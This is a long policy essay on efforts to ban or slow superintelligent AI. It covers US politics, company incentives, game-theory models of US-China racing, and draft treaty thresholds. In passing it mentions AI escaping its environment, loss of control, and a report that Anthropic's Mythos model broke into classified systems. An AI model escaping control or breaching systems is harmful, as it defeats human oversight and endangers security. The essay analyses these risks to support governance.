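President Trump had resisted controls well before September. Koonin recounts that Trump withdrew an ambitious draft of the June executive order on model testing because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI. Koonin describes the version Trump signed as voluntary, with explicit wording that it must not be read as a licence requirement. Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

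On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill that two thirds of voters told pollsters they supported. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Work on the most advanced systems that fall short of this would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and companies would then need federal approval to deploy those systems. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

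Trump chose a voluntary pact instead. On 29 September he hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of Musk's xAI. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, and Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the term in place of "AI". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The document mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei called the accord "a start".

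Trump then set up a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In mid-October the task force told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have convened a board committee to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

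Trump's statements on AI kept shifting. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" to manage but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He went from denying the danger to partly admitting it within about two months, so he may be open to persuasion. His policy changed less, and the companies could meet every measure he accepted without slowing down.

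### What happened to the pace

The AI companies did not visibly slow down. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI ability. Epoch AI reported that this beat the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and was above the earlier trend. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain would normally take more than four months. OpenAI roughly matched the record with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. On 18 November Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks.

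These releases are weaker evidence of bad faith than they seem, because the companies had probably done much of the work on the models before September. A firm could honestly decide to slow down and still release what it had nearly finished. Altman's promise is also almost impossible to check, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast it would otherwise have gone. Models released in the second half of 2027 will be a fairer test. But if serious danger was six to twelve months away, as Amodei said, the companies kept releasing record-setting models for two of those months.

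### The money at stake

By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The figure somewhat overstates their stake in AI because it includes some unrelated items and leases of up to 30 years. Still, Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

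A ban on development would do more damage to the valuations of AI companies than to investments in data centres, which could still run existing models for paying customers. The valuations depend on models the companies have yet to build. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI sought at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

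The same prospectus warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who believes this warning has little reason to act by herself. If she sells her shares, someone else buys them and Anthropic carries on as before. A law that stopped every company at once would not leave her worse off than other investors, but she would still lose money.

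Company rules can weaken this pressure. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Under the structure in Anthropic's public filing of 26 October, ordinary shareholders have almost no control because a trust elects most of the board and the co-founders hold just over half the vote on nearly everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). They could not vote to make the company go faster. But Anthropic must keep attracting investors and customers, who can go to a faster rival.

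### Would voters resist a ban?

Koonin expects the fatal opposition to a ban to come from the doctors, farmers and others who benefit from using AI, a much wider group than investors. Few of them seem to have used the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, to defend AI. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and those favouring safety rules did well, but judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

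Koonin has two good replies. First, the complaints that candidates took up were mostly about how companies use AI and how much power it consumes, as he said they would be. Second, nobody has yet had to give anything up, which also weakens the evidence from polls in which large majorities accept slower development. His prediction concerns the third or fifth year of a ban, when a patient reads that a better cancer test might have existed by now.

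But his own account of climate policy, in which resistance comes from the identifiable groups that bear the costs, suggests that he has misidentified the likely opponents of a ban on developing ASI. The ban would leave today's medical and farming tools in service, so doctors and farmers would each lose only a little, in the form of improvements they have never seen. The large, immediate losses would fall on a few dozen companies, their investors and their suppliers, who can afford lobbyists. They did badly in the 2026 elections, but a treaty also has to pass the Senate, where they need far fewer people on their side.

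### Ratification in the United States

When all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. Neither party has held two thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so any treaty needs votes from both parties. Republican voters are much less likely than Democrats to call the risks of AI very serious. The Senate has refused major arms agreements before. President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and three years later the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48.

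Even successful ratification takes time. In 2010, the Senate took more than eight months after signature to approve New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and largely continued earlier agreements. That is longer than the shortest warning Amodei gave in September.

Presidents can get around the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties. They can make an agreement that both houses approve by ordinary majorities, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 with a five-year freeze on missile launchers. They can also make a commitment on their own authority, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Ratification offers less protection than it seems to, because presidents have also left ratified treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

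A domestic law such as the Sanders bill would be harder for a later president to abandon, since only Congress can repeal it. The bill will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to Transformer, the Democratic victory makes strong AI legislation much more likely, but Trump would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. An override takes two thirds of both houses, which is more than a treaty requires. The law would also bind only people under American jurisdiction, and Sanders says that avoiding the most dangerous AI will require an agreement with China.

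### Making and keeping a promise in China

China's government could make such a commitment much faster. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party's leaders make the decision, and no opposition party can delay them. They can also overrule large companies. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock-market launch of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days before it was due to become the largest in history. Its founder, Jack Ma, had just publicly criticised the country's financial regulation.

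Keeping the commitment would be harder, because China's leadership relies on local officials whose careers depend on growth. When Beijing ordered cuts in air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. Enforcement improved only after the central government sent its own inspectors. Provinces now compete for AI companies and data centres, which gives local officials a similar reason to protect them. A convinced leader in Beijing might therefore sign a ban in good faith and still not know what a company favoured by officials in Anhui was training.

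Some Western proposals, including ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path*, would have independent national regulators enforce the limits. Chinese regulators answer to the Party and cannot easily defy it, though this may matter less than it seems. China's nuclear safety agencies are not independent either, yet they have a good record in civil nuclear power and work with international inspectors. Competent central control can achieve much of what independent regulators do elsewhere, but only while the leadership wants the rules enforced. If the leaders changed their minds, no court or legislature would stop them, and outsiders might not find out for some time.

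### What more persuasion would change

The American president is the most valuable person to convince. A president who believed the danger was grave could open negotiations, back a testing law and ask Congress for the antitrust waiver. None of these steps requires new technology, and a Congress that shared the president's view could quickly change competition law. Trump's refusals are therefore evidence that leaders have not acted because they are unconvinced. The exception is his condition that the United States must not fall far behind China, since a president who feared AI might insist on it more firmly.

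Persuading the chief executives further would achieve little. Amodei and Altman already say that the danger justifies going slower, but their companies still released record-setting models within two months. Each company would lose customers and capital by slowing down alone, and only a rule that binds its rivals can change that. Investors would still have reason to oppose such a rule unless governments compensated them for the data centres that companies have already ordered.

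In the US Senate, both parties would have to be persuaded and stay persuaded through several elections, because a president elected on a promise to restart development could withdraw from the agreement. In China, persuading a handful of people might be enough to get the agreement signed, but those leaders would still need their own inspectors to find out what the provinces were doing.

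## Why rival states race, and when they would stop

A president who came to fear AI might either drop or insist on Trump's condition that the United States must not fall far behind China. Which response makes sense depends on how the danger compares with the gain from winning a race and the loss from coming second.

### A model of two states

Suppose two states each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race towards ASI or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. A state that races alone gains W from its lead, and the other loses K. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each state's expected payoff is (W − K)/2. Racing may also cause a catastrophe in which each state loses C, whichever state caused it. The probability of catastrophe is p₁ if one state races and p₂ if both do.

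| A state's expected score | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −K − p₁C |
| It races | W − p₁C | (W − K)/2 − p₂C |

If its rival holds back, a state gets W − p₁C by racing and 0 by also holding back. Holding back is therefore better only if p₁ is greater than W/C.

If its rival races, a state does better by racing too only if (W − K)/2 − p₂C is greater than −K − p₁C, which simplifies to (W + K)/2 > (p₂ − p₁)C. The left side is what the state gains by contesting the race instead of conceding it, and the right side is the extra danger it creates by joining in.

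Let W and K both be 10 and C be 100, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as losing the race. A leader should refuse to race alone if she puts the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. The table shows three sets of beliefs about the danger.

| p₁ and p₂ | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both racing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 8% | 5 | −15 | −8 | Race, whatever the rival does |
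| 15% and 20% | −5 | −25 | −20 | Do what the rival does |
| 15% and 30% | −5 | −25 | −30 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

At 5 and 8 per cent, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and score −8, although both would score 0 if neither raced. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who expect some country to cheat have leaders like these in mind.

At 15 and 20 per cent, each state prefers to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. To calculate how confident it must be, let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then scores −25(1 − q) on average, and racing scores −5q − 20(1 − q). The two are equal when q is one half, so a state should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that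 its rival will.

At 15 and 30 per cent, a second racer adds so much danger that a state does better to stay out even if its rival is racing.

W, K and C are the same in all three rows. Only the leaders' beliefs about the danger differ, and that difference is enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both sides can get their best outcome by stopping. The persuasion and structural explanations are therefore not independent. Two governments that appear trapped by rivalry may be racing because each puts the danger at 5 per cent. But persuasion may not be enough, because in the assurance game even two convinced leaders can end up racing if each expects the other to.

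Persuasion can also backfire, because a leader who learns that ASI is more powerful than she thought may raise her estimate of the winner's gains as well as of the danger. If W and K rise from 10 to 20, the same 15 and 20 per cent beliefs that produced an assurance game produce a prisoner's dilemma again, because racing alone now scores 5. Something like this seems to have happened in Washington when officials decided to keep the technology from foreigners after Anthropic's Mythos model broke into classified systems.

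In the model, a winner still collects W after everyone has died, which is strange. If the gains and losses of the race count only when there is no catastrophe, the confidence needed at 15 and 20 per cent drops from 50 to 35 per cent. A leader who is certain that any ASI would kill everyone would then have nothing to gain by racing, whatever her rival does. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about such a leader, but few leaders are that certain.

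### How much assurance a state needs

Other researchers, using different assumptions, have also found that a race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. They assume that one of the two will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace people at most economic and military tasks. If acceleration raises a country's chance of getting there first from 50 to 70 per cent, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma only when the advantage of finishing first rather than second is at least five times the expected harm from the added danger. If the advantage is smaller, they are in an assurance game.

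In the RAND model, no country holds back against a rival that accelerates, because one hasty country creates all the danger and a second adds none. The same is true in the simple model when p₁ equals p₂, since C then drops out of the comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a bleaker race, in which the players continue however large the catastrophe would be. The case for holding back therefore depends largely on whether a second racer adds to the danger. It probably does, because competition leaves less time for testing. But a leader who thinks her rival will cause the catastrophe anyway has little reason to stay out of the race.

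*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for an American race to ASI actually supports restraint. People who want such a race tend to assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. The paper accepts both assumptions. A nuclear power that saw its deterrent about to become useless would then have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. It would hold off only if it did not understand what ASI could do, did not know how far the Americans had got, or thought it might win the race itself. But the United States has no reason to race a rival that does not understand ASI, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. If the rival is close enough to hope for victory, the United States has no lead that would give it time to work on safety.

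They see two further dangers. A machine that could defeat any army would threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Only very rapid progress would produce such a military lead, and that would leave little time to work out how to control the machine. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. For the example to fit their definition, a state that races alone must get 2 and the one that holds back must get 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think inspection could be "far from perfect" and still work.

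Another example in the same paper has the opposite result. In it, the United States is 90 per cent sure that it can control an ASI, and it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. Building ASI therefore carries a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20 per cent for holding back, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too.

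The required confidence rises from 11 to 90 per cent because victory is worth more in the second example. In the first, a lone winner scores 2 out of 10, barely more than the loser, which makes sense if victory brings war or tyranny. In the second, the example with China, an ASI that stays under American control does America no harm. Imperfect inspections would therefore satisfy leaders who accept that winning is itself dangerous, but most of those who want their country to win don't accept this.

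Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), also compare competition over AI to the stag hunt, an assurance game in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. For them, the stag partly represents preventing dangerous mistakes, such as a crisis in which each side overestimates the other. States can agree on this more easily than on a ban, because they don't give up a lead by helping to prevent an accidental war.

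In November 2026, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly called mutual restraint on frontier AI "the rational choice for each state" in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*. The simple model supports this without qualification only if a second racer adds a lot of danger. In an assurance game, restraint is rational only for a state that expects its rival to hold back too; otherwise, racing is rational. The companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and audit. The claim that restraint is rational depends on something like this being true.

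In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, accepts that restraint makes sense only if a state is confident enough that the other side is constrained. But Wagman thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

How much assurance a state needs also depends on how soon it expects AGI. In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, each country earns some profit in every round, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if it catches the other accelerating. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat can keep both from racing, even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that both earn more at a steady pace than in a race and that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. If AGI might arrive in the next round, a country that accelerated could win before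 the other's retaliation reduced its profits. So if campaigners convince a leader that AGI is near, but not that it is very dangerous, that leader has less reason to cooperate than one who thinks AGI is decades away.

### Whether states should know who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. All teams have the same level of enmity, which sets how much they mind losing to a rival. At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

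Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, the formulas give two teams a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both know everyone's capability, the chance rises to 67 per cent. A leader that knows the runner-up's capability can be only as cautious as its lead allows, and most leads are small. Halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to zero for teams that know no one's capability and to 42 per cent for teams that know everyone's.

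This seems to count against proposals that the United States and China tell each other about their most advanced systems, but Armstrong and colleagues give their teams no way to call off the race. Secrecy may make a race safer but also harder to end, because in an assurance game each state needs to know whether the other has stopped, and keeps racing if it can't tell. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, supports this. In its model, two firms choose how fast to approach a shared danger, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The firms race perpetually when the risk is low, but not when it is high.

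### A leader and a laggard

The simple model treats the two states as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one of them a lead. Each state either races or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its ASI. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state slower. The table applies the paper's formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure what the technology can do. The figures show the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

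| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 60% | Below 2.1 | 2.1 to 6.9 | Never | Above 6.9 |
| 80% | Below 2.9 | Never | 2.9 to 3.1 | Above 3.1 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

Roussel and colleagues write that states are most tempted to sprint when they are neck and neck. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both powers would then get the technology at about the same time and neither could dominate the other. The formulas partly support both views. Equal states can settle on a pause once losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, whereas a laggard whose rival has an 80 per cent chance of winning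 keeps racing until it would be about 3 times as bad. But a truce between equals is also harder to rely on, because it depends on mutual trust over a very wide range, until losing control would be 8.9 times as bad.

A large lead can create a different problem, in which the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard races to overtake it. This happens within a range of costs when the leader is a 90 per cent favourite. American sceptics expect China to behave this way. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. The paper claims that the rule of law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not.

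In the model, if China's leaders think losing control would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good, they hold back as long as the United States does too, even when China is behind in a winner-takes-all race. For the sceptics to be right that China would cheat, its leaders would have to fear losing control less. Against a 90 per cent favourite, for example, they would race only if they thought losing control was less than about 3.7 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The NIPP argument about motives therefore also depends on what Chinese leaders believe, and outsiders have little evidence of that.

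Another difficulty is that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, as Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Salib wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress if China refuses a mutual slowdown. In the model, this threat lowers what China can expect to gain from racing, but it would not make second place more acceptable, and a Chinese leader might take it as proof that the United States wants to win.

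The model of Roussel and colleagues suits a temporary pause better than a ban. In their formulas one of the two states, usually the leader, still builds ASI after both have paused. A ban under which nobody builds it might appeal more to a laggard. They also think a pause is becoming more likely because fear of losing control is rising, and they cite expert statements, polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023. This forecast needs some discounting, partly because two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Ferguson (2026) also notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the American safety institute no longer has "safety" in its name and that its budget is $10 million, less than the pay of one senior researcher at a top company.

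### More than two racers

Extra competitors usually make disaster more likely. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent when nobody knows anyone's capability, and from 67 to 83 per cent when everyone knows everyone's. However, extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

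A ban is harder to sustain with more rivals because each state must be confident that all the others are complying. Suppose a state will hold back only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that nobody else is racing, and it is 90 per cent sure of each rival separately. It would hold back if it had only one rival, but with seven rivals that decide independently, its confidence that none is racing falls to 48 per cent, so it races.

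Researchers disagree about how many rivals matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and warns that the least cautious actor may decide the outcome for everyone. Most of those programmes could not afford a frontier training run today. Roussel and colleagues consider only two players because, they argue, computing power and talent are so concentrated, though they expect more states to become capable later. Each new entrant would make assurance harder to provide, which is a reason to agree early.

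Companies are racing each other too, and Ferguson describes both their race and the one between the superpowers as barely controlled. He expects a détente between Washington and Beijing to ease the pressure on companies. It would remove one of their best arguments against regulation, that China would overtake them. But they would still compete for customers and capital, and a company that expects rules soon may hurry to release what it has.

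### How people behave in simulated races

Unlike formal models, which assume that players calculate correctly, simulation games put people in the roles of governments and companies and let them improvise. The best-documented one is *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams develop AI over several simulated years. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues published lessons from 43 sessions held over four years. They observed that teams that were falling behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict, which Katzke and Futerman cite as evidence for the danger of war. Players also made international agreements but found them hard to keep.

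These games are useful for finding moves that a two-by-two table leaves out, such as sabotage or an attack on a data centre, but they are poor evidence of how often such moves would happen. The designers decide how powerful AI becomes and how fast, the facilitators drew the lessons from their own experience, and players don't suffer the consequences of a war they start.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which participants in a stylised race repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe option. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Appetite for risk alone did not explain their choices.

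These results roughly match the models' predictions. Participants who copied their opponent behaved as players in an assurance game should, and laggards took risks, like the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model. The experiment also suggests that one side's restraint can encourage the other's. But the stakes were small, and nobody risked a war or an election, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of how a head of government would weigh them.

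### Private doubts and the hope of a safe win

Most of the models assume that both sides see the same danger and know that they do. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both list this assumption as a limitation, and it may be the most serious one for a ban. Suppose an American president puts the danger at 15 and 20 per cent, which makes restraint worthwhile if China holds back. But she thinks it more likely than not that Chinese leaders put the danger at 5 and 8 per cent, and leaders with those beliefs race whatever anyone else does. She therefore thinks the chance of Chinese restraint is below the 50 per cent she needs, so she races.

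China's leaders might hold the same view as the president and make the same calculation about her. Both governments would then race despite being convinced of the danger. More evidence of danger would help only if each side could see that the other had accepted it. Private briefings do little to show this, and a joint scientific assessment that both governments publicly endorse would do more.

A leader may also think that ASI is very dangerous if her rival builds it but fairly safe if her own country does. Suppose she estimates the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent if only her rival races, 20 per cent if both race, and 5 per cent if only her own country races. If her rival holds back, racing scores 5, which is better than holding back too. If her rival races, racing scores −20 and holding back scores −25. She therefore races in either case, although she is as worried about her rival's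 ASI as the leaders in the assurance game are. If both leaders think this way, they are back in a prisoner's dilemma, and general warnings about AI will make each of them more anxious to win.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* that people who reason like this overestimate the prize and forget that racing makes the rival more likely to race. The experiment with human players supports the second objection. If a state's restraint makes its rival more likely to hold back, racing is worse for that state than the table of scores suggests. But the effect on a rival is uncertain and a lead is visible, so a confident leader may still choose to race. To change her mind, campaigners would have to show her that her country's project is unsafe. The most persuasive evidence would come from her own scientists, some of whom want to build the system.

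## How draft treaties define what is forbidden

A treaty banning superintelligence would have to specify which acts count as building it. Inspectors cannot tell how intelligent a machine is by visiting a data centre, but they can count the chips there, read the training code and test a finished model. Drafters therefore have to write the ban as limits on things like these.

### Capability or computation

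A treaty can forbid AI systems with certain capabilities, or it can limit the inputs used to make them, above all computation. People fear the capabilities, but developers can measure those only after training, when the forbidden system already exists and someone may have copied its weights. Computation is only a proxy for capability, but developers have to plan and pay for it in advance, so inspectors can object before a training run begins. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but they chose computation because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

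Definitions based on capability are also hard to set at the right level. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would forbid even a system that only matches people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some existing models may do so. On the day in September 2026 that Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill might therefore outlaw a product already in use.

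Scher and colleagues set a much higher threshold, defining ASI as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition excludes today's products, but nobody could safely test whether a new system met it. AI companies publish narrower capability thresholds, for example for help with biological weapons, but these differ so much that outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed one.

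Lawmakers have often used computation instead. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) notes that scholars and some AI companies have also supported such thresholds. These rules lead to reports and safety checks, but none forbids a training run because of its size. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, likewise recommends a threshold that triggers oversight rather than a ban.

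The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, suggests regulating developers by size, for instance by their annual spending on AI research or computation. This would also cover experiments that a limit on single training runs can miss. This approach suits domestic law better than a treaty between rivals, because a government that wanted to cheat could divide the work among several small companies or give it to a military laboratory with secret accounts.

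### Two early drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits. The treaty would also ban any system that met its definition of human-level AI or ASI, in case someone found a way to build one with less computation.

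Miotti's treaty covers possession and use as well as development, which was more practical in 2023 than it is now. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments can no longer stop people from using these models, so they try only to prevent large modifications to them.

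Small choices of wording can also create loopholes. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time. A literal reading of the cap would exclude most of the computation in a modern training run. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total in the format the developer used, whichever is higher.

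ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* (2024), which aims to prevent ASI for 20 years, defines what is forbidden more by capability than Miotti's treaty does. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (starship006, 2024), a blog post, lists the plan's four conditions: no AIs that improve other AIs, no AIs that can break out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps AI below superhuman level. The blogger expects these conditions to be burdensome and unpopular. The ban on AIs that improve AIs could be especially burdensome, because a strict reading would stop engineers from using AI to write ordinary training code.

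Under ControlAI's proposals, national regulators would license developers whose models exceed set thresholds for computation or for scores on tests of general intelligence. In its briefing for British lawmakers, ControlAI adds that regulators could prohibit dangerous behaviour even in models below the thresholds. This partly makes up for the weakness of a compute threshold, but regulators could use this power only after someone had built the model and noticed what it could do.

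### What the MIRI agreement forbids

The most detailed draft is the agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in November 2025 and published in conference proceedings in July 2026. It has three compute thresholds:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, hand over its code and give supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
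- Above 10²³ FLOP, further training of an existing model is forbidden.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, all training is forbidden.

The highest limit is about 500 times smaller than the largest known training run. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have exceeded it. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than ten times the limit, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, and because they expect better methods to produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

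Countries would also have to declare every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move these clusters into monitored facilities within 120 days. With optimistic settings, someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could do 10²² operations of unapproved training in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴.

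The agreement restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or to evade the thresholds;
- better methods of making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A technical body would sort this research into work that it monitors and work that is prohibited. Countries also could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work.

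Many AI activities would stay legal. People could keep using existing models, and anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. The technical body could even allow training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

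Those two countries would join first and form the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. Other states would join later, and the council could admit some of them as members. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes it hard to include as a signatory. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

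The technical body could change the thresholds unless either country vetoed the change. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Deeper amendments would need only the council's consensus, so other members could be bound by terms they never accepted. All parties would meet every three years to review the agreement.

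The agreement has no end date. A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After withdrawing, it would remain subject to the agreement's provisions on force. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits after researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, but no article requires this. Miotti's draft, by contrast, lets an international agency lift the cap once the agency has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and ASI safely.

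| | Miotti | *A Narrow Path* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | Licences for large or highly capable models | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ban based on capability | Human-level AI and ASI | AI that improves AI, escapes, lacks bounds or could become superhuman | ASI |
| Who applies it | States, then an international agency | National regulators, then international institutions | The United States and China, through a technical body |
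| Intended duration | Until an agency can build ASI safely | 20 years | Unlimited |
| Notice to withdraw | 6 months | — | 12 months |

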